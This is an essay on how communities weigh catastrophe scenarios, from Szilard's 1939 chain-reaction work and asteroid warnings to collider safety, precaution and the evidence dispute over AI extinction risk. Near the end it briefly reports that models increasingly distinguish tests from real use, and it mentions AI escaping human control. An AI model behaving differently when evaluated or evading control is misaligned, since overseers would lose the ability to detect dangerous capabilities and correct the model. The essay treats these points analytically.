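# How communities decide which catastrophic technology scenarios to take seriously

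## What it means for a community to take a catastrophe seriously

A catastrophe scenario describes how a technology or a natural hazard could kill a large part of humanity or end civilisation. People have proposed such scenarios for nuclear weapons, asteroids, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence (AI). Some have led to research budgets or voluntary limits on publication, while others have been joked about or ignored. How people respond to a scenario depends on their habits and interests as well as the evidence for it.

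In 2015, one warning about AI got two very different receptions. That January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Researchers from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged $10 million. By July, FLI had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, recommended $1,186,000 towards the programme.

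The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, responded with a mock prize. In January ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse had won its annual Luddite Award, with 27 per cent of a public vote. The nine other nominees included the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and states that limited automatic licence-plate readers. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday talk erodes support for AI research by frightening policymakers and the public.

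The two groups' views were closer than the prize suggests. Atkinson conceded that few people invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research to make AI safe. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, called the Terminator version of the scenario a distraction from the real issues. Many of the projects on Kumar's list had little to do with catastrophe. One team would study AI's economic effects, and another would build systems that explain their decisions. The groups disagreed about how to handle a warning that nobody had proved or disproved. In its announcement, ITIF objected to the harm that talking about the scenario might do, but did not argue that the scenario was impossible.

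### Degrees of seriousness

People can take a scenario seriously to four degrees: they can discuss it, investigate it, fund work on it, or change their behaviour because of it. A community may reach one degree without the others. In his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, the philosopher William James called a hypothesis "live" if it strikes a person as a real possibility and "dead" if it does not. He measured liveness by willingness to act, which fits these four degrees well. For example, a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis believes in it to that extent. On this account, liveness depends on the thinker as well as the hypothesis, so the same scenario can be live in one laboratory and dead in another.

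All four degrees appeared in early 1939, when physicists in New York asked whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had worked on the idea since 1934. He thought a chain reaction could produce violent explosions, so he had assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By December 1938 he had given up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. If the split released neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and a bomb might be possible.

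Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences* that he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to urge secrecy on Enrico Fermi, and that Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that they might die of it.

Szilard needed a gram of radium for the experiment. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that it would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend, an inventor, to rent the radium. Columbia University let him use its equipment for three months. Szilard put this caution down to the idea being perhaps "a little too fantastic to be entirely respectable". On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. The physicists then briefly changed their behaviour. Szilard's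 group and Fermi's each sent their results to the *Physical Review* and asked it to delay publication. The delay ended within weeks, after Frédéric Joliot's group in France reported the same discovery in *Nature* and the head of Columbia's physics department decided in favour of publishing.

Fermi's "Nuts!" has since become a stock example of expert dismissal. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases*, a chapter on errors of judgment about global risks by an AI theorist who has long warned of extinction, cites it as the reply of a man who thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. Szilard's own account does not quite bear this out. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and was setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons. What a scientist says about a scenario is apparently a weaker guide to how seriously he takes it than what he does with his time. (Some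 caution is in order about the whole story, which Szilard told onto tape long afterwards, knowing that he had been right about the bomb.)

Governments can also say a danger deserves preparation but spend little on it. NASA quotes statements from 1991 and 1994 in which a US House of Representatives committee called the chances of a large asteroid impact "extremely small" but thought it prudent to assess the threat and prepare for it. So a body can take a danger seriously without thinking it likely. In 1995 NASA promised Congress to find all potentially dangerous objects within ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, citing a British task force's findings, reported that NASA then spent about $2 million a year on the search and fell years behind. American astronomers complained of a "giggle factor", the tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings.

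### Ways of setting a scenario aside

A community that does nothing about a scenario may have refuted it, judged it too unlikely to matter, or never examined it. These can look the same from the outside, and "nobody takes that seriously" is true in all three cases.

Refutation means giving a reason why the described events cannot happen. Later in 1939 Szilard and Fermi came to believe that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek told them they were wrong. Water slows the neutrons down, as the reaction requires, but it also absorbs them. Using less water would save neutrons, but the uranium would then absorb more of them without splitting. Szilard immediately dropped the water system. Placzek had refuted only one way to sustain a chain reaction, though, and the first working reactor, in 1942, used graphite instead of water.

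Fermi's 10 per cent was a "too unlikely" judgment. He thought the scenario was possible, but that its probability fell below the threshold for taking it seriously. Rabi accepted the number for the sake of argument but rejected the threshold.

Failure to examine leaves the fewest traces. James asked why so few scientists even looked at the evidence for telepathy, and recalled a leading biologist telling him that scientists ought to suppress it even if it were true, since it would upset the uniformity of nature on which their work relied. Telepathy is a useful example because most scientists today would say that science lost nothing by ignoring it, and so a community can be right about something it never examined. For human extinction, the best-known measure of neglect comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Endgame Philosophy* (Schuster and Woods, 2021) recounts that he searched an academic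 database in 2013 and found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". The count suggests neglect, but it includes only papers that use that phrase, and researchers can study nuclear war or pandemics, which could kill a great many people, without using it.

### Alarms, framings and forecasts

A false alarm is a warning that people heeded or widely believed although the danger was not real, and a missed alarm is one they dismissed although the danger was real. Someone who runs from leaves moved only by the wind has acted on a false alarm. If he ignores the rustling and a leopard steps out, that is a missed alarm. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) describes a theory that human minds lean towards false alarms because our ancestors could come to serious harm if they failed to notice a real enemy.

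It is often hard to tell whether a warning about a rare disaster was sound. If no neutrons had appeared in March 1939, Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent would still have been reasonable, since events with that probability fail to happen nine times in ten. A warning can also prompt people to remove the danger, and then it looks like a false alarm. Doctors' judgments are easier to check because they see so many patients. Yudkowsky cites a study of 1,531 people with a cough. Where physicians were most confident of pneumonia, they put the probability at 88 per cent on average, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it. Researchers could find that error only by counting cases, and there is no comparable set of cases for human extinction.

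People who frame a technology optimistically start from its benefits and from past adaptation, and ask for proof of danger. ITIF (2015) is a pure example, introducing its nominees with a call for "risk-taking and faith in the future". People who frame a technology pessimistically start from how it could end in disaster and ask for proof of safety. Szilard took this approach to uranium. He recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. They placed the burden of proof differently, meaning they disagreed about which side should lose if the evidence was inconclusive. A framing is therefore different from a forecast. The House committee, for example, started from the disaster even though it expected no asteroid.

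A forecast can take an inside view, which works from the causal details of the case at hand, or an outside view, which works from how often similar things happened before. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, psychologists asked students near the end of year-long thesis projects when they realistically expected to submit, and when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could. On average the students took 55 days, 22 days longer than their realistic guess and 7 days longer than their worst case. A student would probably have predicted better by asking how late last year's theses were, which is the outside view, than by adding up the chapters still to write, which is the inside view.

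The outside view needs a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. Last year's theses are an obvious choice for a forecast about a thesis, but AI has no obvious reference class. A forecaster who groups AI with electricity and the railways will start from a different historical record than one who groups it with nuclear weapons.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Second World War killed some 60 million people but was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. An asteroid that left no survivors would be one. Cases between these two are harder to classify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds the notion "not completely clear" and surveys rival definitions, including some based on what actually happens and others based on what one could expect beforehand.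 If a war left only a few thousand people alive and their descendants rebuilt everything against the odds, it may count as an existential catastrophe under a definition based on expectations, but it would not under one based on outcomes.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Published figures range from under 0.01 per cent to over 95 per cent, though the people who give them often mean different things by "doom", consider different periods, or assume that someone will build AI more capable than humans.

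### Causes of belief and reasons for it

When two groups disagree this much, each is tempted to explain why the other holds its beliefs instead of answering its arguments. These explanations may well be correct. Davies and Roy-Stang, for example, discuss how cognitive biases could distort the public's perception of AI and its risks. But explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show whether it is true, and logicians call the mistake of assuming it does the genetic fallacy.

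James listed the influences that make ideas live or dead for us, among them "fear and hope, prejudice and passion, imitation and partisanship". He told his audience that they all believed in molecules and in necessary progress for no reasons worthy of the name, but because the opinions had prestige. Physicists have since confirmed molecules beyond reasonable doubt, while the idea of necessary progress has held up less well, even though the same social cause had produced both beliefs.

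Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief is probably true if a reliable process produced it, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight. Inferring from its cause that a belief is false is much harder, because it requires a process that yields falsehoods more often than truths. Such processes are rare; Klement's example is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, like a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right half the time. Finding that wishful thinking produced a belief may show that the believer lacks justification, but not that the belief is false.

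When a community dismisses or fears a catastrophe scenario for social reasons, its reaction is poor evidence about the danger, but the danger itself is unchanged. Suppose scientists laughed at asteroid warnings only to protect their standing, an example of what sociologists call boundary work (a profession's effort to mark some claims or people as not belonging to its science). Their laughter would carry no information about asteroids. Similarly, if some AI researchers came to fear extinction because their friends did, or because grants went to people who did, their fear would lose its weight as evidence about AI.

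Yudkowsky, in *The Genetic Fallacy*, objects to drawing the line too sharply, asking what could make a belief reliable if not its causes. People who cannot work out a chess position trust the computer Deep Blue because they understand what kind of program produced the move. Most of us likewise cannot check the arguments of physicists and AI researchers, so it matters a great deal how they reached their views. This seems right, and it is compatible with Klement's point. Learning that an expert opinion has a bad cause removes a reason for deferring to it. One then has to go back to the evidence or to other experts, and these may not support the opposite opinion.

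Yudkowsky describes an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke came into a room under a door. When subjects sat alone, 75 per cent left to report it. The figure was 38 per cent in groups of three, and 10 per cent when a subject sat with two of the experimenters' confederates who ignored the smoke. The smoke was the same each time, so company accounts for the difference. The people who stayed did so for a bad reason, but they were safe because the experimenters had staged the smoke.

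Yudkowsky's rule is to refute an opponent's factual errors before discussing their psychology. He notes that a critic may call a novel about an asteroid strike overwrought, but one can estimate the annual probability of a strike only from astronomy and the historical record. This is a good rule, but it applies to Yudkowsky too. The same chapter lists many psychological reasons why people fail to act on existential risks, and none of them shows that any particular risk is real.

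### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Social theory can explain why a group attends to one danger and ignores another, but not which danger is larger. Experiments isolate a single influence on judgment, usually among volunteers with little at stake, and don't show how strongly it affects a government. Forecasting tournaments score people's probabilities against events, which shows who predicts well over months or a few years, but nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. Surveys record what experts believe and the reasons they give, which may not be what caused those beliefs. Case histories show in detail what happened to a warning, but historians often choose them knowing the ending, as with Szilard. Audits of past warnings come closest to a track record, although they miss warnings that nobody wrote down and can't include a case of human extinction. Philosophical argument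 can show how much evidence a warning needs before people should act on it, given what they could lose by wrongly acting or wrongly ignoring it, but it adds no new facts about any hazard.

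## Philosophical arguments about how much evidence a warning needs

Fermi and Rabi disagreed about how probable a danger has to be before people should act on it. Simple arithmetic shows what that threshold depends on.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, plus the cost C. The precaution is worth taking when the expected saving, prL, exceeds C. Rearranged, this gives

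p > C/(rL).

If the loss is $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and a precaution removes 10 per cent of the risk, then rL is $10 trillion. The threshold is 0.1 per cent if the precaution costs $10 billion and 10 per cent if it costs $1 trillion.

You can't tell from someone's P(doom) alone which policies they should support. Suppose two officials agree that p is 1 per cent. The expected saving is $100 billion, so both should buy the first precaution and refuse the second. If one speaks for the cheap measure and the other against the expensive one, they will sound as if they disagree about the danger when they agree. They could also disagree about r. An official who thinks the $10 billion programme would remove only 0.5 per cent of the risk has a threshold of 2 per cent, so she will vote against it even though she and her colleague agree on p.

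The formula treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 trillion, although most people would pay extra to avoid ruin. It also requires a price for the loss, and there is no agreed price for human extinction.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in his 1953 article *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it would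 not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1 per cent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and may have done so on too little evidence. Heather Douglas later strengthened Rudner's argument with a case from toxicology, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out makes a missed alarm more likely. Scientists have to make this choice before they have a probability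 to report. Jeffrey's approach seems to work well for weather forecasters, who can check thousands of old forecasts, but badly for anyone estimating a risk for the first time.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies the idea to AI. He quotes Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge centres that study such risks, concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, but the agency's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. For AI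 that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

Price moves rather quickly from the bar for investigating a scenario to the bar for giving up a technology. A one-in-10-million chance of extinction may well justify an investigation, because investigating costs little. Whether it justifies giving up a technology depends on what people would lose. Airlines reached their safety record at a price that passengers will pay, but nobody knows what the same record would cost for AI. The argument from inductive risk also does not change how likely the danger is. Douglas says explicitly that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence.

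### Precaution and its critics

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a stricter rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in 1979. He argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one, because modern technology can do irreversible harm on a global scale and we cannot predict its distant effects well enough to weigh them against each other. He also argued that nobody is entitled to gamble with the existence of humanity as they might with their own money. When the possible loss is that great, he thought, its probability hardly matters. He did allow leaders to take enormous risks to save people from a mortal threat, though not for the sake of progress.

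In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a milder version of the precautionary principle. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version rules out one excuse for inaction and is otherwise compatible with the threshold. A group of scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 called for a stronger version. They wanted precautions even where nobody had fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

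The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any step that could do serious harm, rules out every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and some patients may die without a drug that a regulator holds back until its maker has proved it safe.

This is a good objection to any rule that counts only the dangers of new technology. It weakens the threshold less, because C can include the harm that the precaution does. Sunstein defended a narrower principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, so long as people also consider the cost of the precaution. The objection is more serious for Jonas's rule. An advocate of rapid AI development could say that AI will help to stop a pandemic that would otherwise end civilisation. There are then two bad prognoses, one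 for building AI and one for holding back, and to choose between them we have to ask which is more probable, a question Jonas had hoped to avoid.

Very large losses cause a different problem. If a philosopher counts all the people who might ever live and sets L a billion times higher than $100 trillion, the threshold for the $10 billion precaution drops from 0.1 per cent to one in a trillion. Almost any story about the end of the world meets that threshold, and by this reasoning the money should go to whoever tells the most extreme one. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God.

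One reply comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which considers the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. Nobody can name a mechanism, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two expected losses cancel out. This reasoning doesn't work for dangers with a plausible mechanism. Another reply is to limit how much any outcome can matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner deciding for humanity whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work. With or without such a limit, the planner spends a great deal on reducing the risk of extinction. If there is a limit to how good life can get in any one year, the planner may give up the technology if some of the risk remains. Without that limit, the hoped-for abundance can outweigh extinction, and the planner may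 go ahead. So optimists can be mugged too, by the promise of unlimited abundance.

Price answers that Pascal's mugging is beside the point for AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. Critics suspect that people produce those probabilities too easily. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the philosophy blog Reflective Altruism, describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone defends an implausible claim by saying that it surely deserves at least a 1 per cent chance, and that 1 per cent is enough when the stakes are so high. The post replies that a strong and implausible claim needs extensive argument before it gets even 1 per cent. I find that hard to dispute as stated, but the two sides disagree about which claims about AI are implausible.

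### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities deserve some suspicion too. Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The possibility that the argument is wrong is called model uncertainty. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

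P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the calculated risk, multiplied by the chance that the argument holds. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. Say there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe if it is. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in 10 million. The total is about 1.01 in 10 million, roughly 100 times the report's figure. If the catastrophe would kill the 6.5 billion people alive when Ord and colleagues wrote, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 660.

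To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts make such mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because the designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

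The main example in these arguments is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Moon or stars. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. But the analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the risk it calculated.

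The experts had in fact missed a gap in the safety argument. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if such disasters were common, anyone around to ask the question would be living on a planet that had so far escaped them. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form, which put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the gap did not reveal a larger danger.

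Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could create black holes that would destroy the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this danger. First, several physical theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate at once. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck inside ordinary matter. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Having several independent arguments protects against error much better than making one argument more precise. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.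 If the risk of disaster would then be one in 10,000, the possibility that both arguments are flawed adds only one in 10 billion to the total risk.

Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of how courts could handle such cases, uses this figure to make the same point as Ord and colleagues, that the chance of the estimate being wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

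Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC's safety report should not have been treated as final. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. This is the weakest part of their case. They admit that nobody has much idea what that risk is, and a physicist could reasonably reply that most mistakes in a proof of safety would not mean that black holes would destroy the Earth. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this is little evidence either way, because a risk of one in 10 million would almost certainly not have led to one.

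Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an unreliable argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when a calculated risk is close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone's argument makes AI catastrophe 99 per cent likely, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10 per cent. Their overall estimate should be about 81 per cent. People who are almost certain of catastrophe therefore have as much reason to worry about model uncertainty as people who are almost certain of safety.

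### What optimists need to show

In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher (2022) defines the stance as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. According to Danaher, defending it takes four premises, all highly controversial. They follow from the definition, since the optimist has to say what counts as good, establish what the world is or will be like, judge that the good outweighs the bad, and give technology much of the credit. Danaher also discusses five critiques, including the treadmill critique (people get used to each improvement and want the next) and the insufficiency critique (technology alone is not enough). He concludes that strong techno-optimism is not intellectually defensible, but that a modest version based on human agency may be, in which people can use technology to make things go well if they work at it.

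The philosopher Peter Königs replied that Danaher's definition differs from a simpler one, on which techno-optimists only think that technology makes the world better. Falling child mortality is good evidence for that simpler view. Danaher's definition also requires that good prevail over bad, and to show this, one would have to add up everything, including the suffering that remains. Neither kind of evidence helps much in judging the risk of rare catastrophes, since a technology could improve life for years and then end it. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

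In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that problems are inevitable but soluble. He argues that if some transformation were impossible however much people knew, a law of nature would have to forbid it. He concludes that people can achieve anything the laws of nature permit if they have the right knowledge, and that all evils come from not knowing enough. He opposes the precautionary principle because he thinks slowing the growth of knowledge leaves us less prepared for dangers nobody has foreseen.

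Even if Deutsch's argument about laws of nature is right, it shows only that a solution exists, which is less than an optimist needs. Physics allows us to deflect an asteroid, but that is no help if astronomers find it a week before it hits. Deutsch does not promise that people will find every solution in time. An optimist who wants to go ahead with a dangerous technology needs evidence that knowledge of how to control it will arrive soon enough, and that early mistakes will be small enough to learn from. The designers of Castle Bravo got a second chance, but Growiec and Prettner, drawing on Yudkowsky and Soares, say that if an AI is powerful enough to take control, people will have to get its goals right on the first critical try. If this is true, people cannot solve the problem in the usual way, by making mistakes and correcting them. Deutsch's optimism looks much better if AI systems fail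 in smaller and visible ways first.

Danaher's modest version of techno-optimism needs less evidence because it claims only that people can steer technology. Past successes at making technologies safer support this claim, though they cannot show that people will manage it with AI. The modest version is also compatible with precaution, since it includes someone who spends her career on AI safety because she believes the problem can be solved. People who cite the many failed predictions of doom usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the present warnings are wrong.

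### The dispute over evidence for AI risk

In AI policy, these arguments have become a dispute about what should count as enough evidence. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. That year, seventeen researchers wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies.

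In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against acting on P(doom). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no comparable past cases of extinction by AI. She can derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI and the societies that use it. Or she can offer her own judgment and point to her track record.

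They think that track records also fail here, and give a thought experiment to show why. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 per cent. It would take around 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which of them is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk without anyone noticing.

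This is a strong argument against treating any particular P(doom) as a measurement, but a weaker one about what to do. A government that turns down the $10 billion precaution behaves as if p were below 0.1 per cent, or as if the precaution did not work, even if nobody has estimated p. One reader raised a related objection in a comment on the essay, questioning how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk.

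Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is political. They say a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions must justify the numbers behind them. Price puts the burden on the other side, because wrongly dismissing a real danger could mean losing everything. The threshold depends on both L, the loss if the danger is real, and C, the burden of acting against it. Price sets a low bar because of L, while Narayanan and Kapoor set a high one because of C, in which they include lost freedom. A single standard of evidence for "AI policy" therefore makes little sense, since a rule that makes companies report accidents needs much less support than a ban on publishing models.

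In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process regulation, which governs how they go about it (like a nutrition label requirement). They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registering models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and compare seven jurisdictions, none of which fully required independent outside risk assessments as of February 2025.

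The simple threshold misses this benefit because it doesn't count what people learn from a precaution. In the earlier example, if p is 5 per cent, the $1 trillion precaution isn't worth buying on present evidence, because p is below the threshold of 10 per cent. But suppose a study could reveal for certain whether the disaster was coming. There is a 5 per cent chance that the disaster is coming, in which case the precaution would save $10 trillion for $1 trillion, a net gain of $9 trillion. The study is therefore worth up to $450 billion. No real study is that good, but the example shows why a lack of evidence is a poor reason not to gather more.

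Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and much of the research comes from firms that regulation would affect. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and say that five of the seventeen researchers had for-profit affiliations that their article did not disclose. These conflicts of interest justify checking the researchers' claims more carefully, but they don't make it wrong to ask for strong evidence before adopting a costly and lasting policy. Casper and colleagues largely concede this when they allow substantive rules to be delayed.

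They may be too quick to call the downsides of process rules negligible. They answer the complaint that paperwork could lead to heavier regulation by saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That seems right if the information is good, but many unreliable warnings could also persuade policymakers.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The 2026 report adds that waiting may help less than one would hope, because more models can now tell a test from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous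 capability before release. Some companies have already moved the burden of proof. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not *rule out* that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes an alternative to summarizing the evidence in a single probability. It uses the example of a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But you have positive evidence for only one starred side out of six, so your Belief in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. Only two sides are definitely blank, so up to four could have a star, and its Plausibility is 4/6. The difference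 between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

Lohn proposes that experts judging the risk of an AI catastrophe give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that it will happen (Belief), their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. A stated probability of 25 per cent could then mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0 for an expert who thinks she knows all she needs to, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 for one who thinks she knows almost nothing. In one study, the probabilities given by worried and unworried forecasters differed by a factor of 250. Lohn shows that even these two groups could have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how strong they find the case against it.

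Separating Belief from Plausibility makes the evidence clearer, but it doesn't tell anyone when to act. For the expert who knows almost nothing, the Belief in catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and its Plausibility is 99.7 per cent, while the threshold for the $1 trillion precaution is 10 per cent. A government that acts on Belief would reject the precaution because the danger hasn't been proved, and one that acts on Plausibility would adopt it because safety hasn't been proved. Choosing between the two numbers is therefore the old choice about where to place the burden of proof.

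Combining experts' judgments can also produce widely varying results. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident of catastrophe. If they are simply ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 per cent, but if they are confident for the rest that nothing will happen, the combined figure is only 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule used. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' opinions about the strength of the evidence as of their probabilities.

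## Arguments used to dismiss pessimists and optimists

Many people dismiss warnings about AI with a short argument instead of estimating a probability. People who believe the warnings also have short arguments for ignoring doubters. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI could well escape human control and cause our extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance of extinction in the next decade above 10 per cent. Within weeks critics replied that the two men had no evidence. Critics also made two arguments that don't address whether the men are right: that their warnings were good advertising, and that talk of extinction hid the damage AI was already doing.

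### Arguments about the scenario itself

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, asked what evidence Coxon had and answered, "None." The reasoning is that nobody has observed an AI system that could kill everyone, and people should not act on claims without evidence. Ryan Calo, a law professor, made the point more carefully in *Undark* magazine in 2023. He saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form hostile intent or get around every attempt to contain it.

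The first premise is true, but it would be true of any extinction scenario until it happened, so direct observation can't be the test. In February 1939, nobody in New York had seen splitting uranium release neutrons either, but Szilard had a mechanism and an experiment that could have counted against it. It is fair to ask AI pessimists for both.

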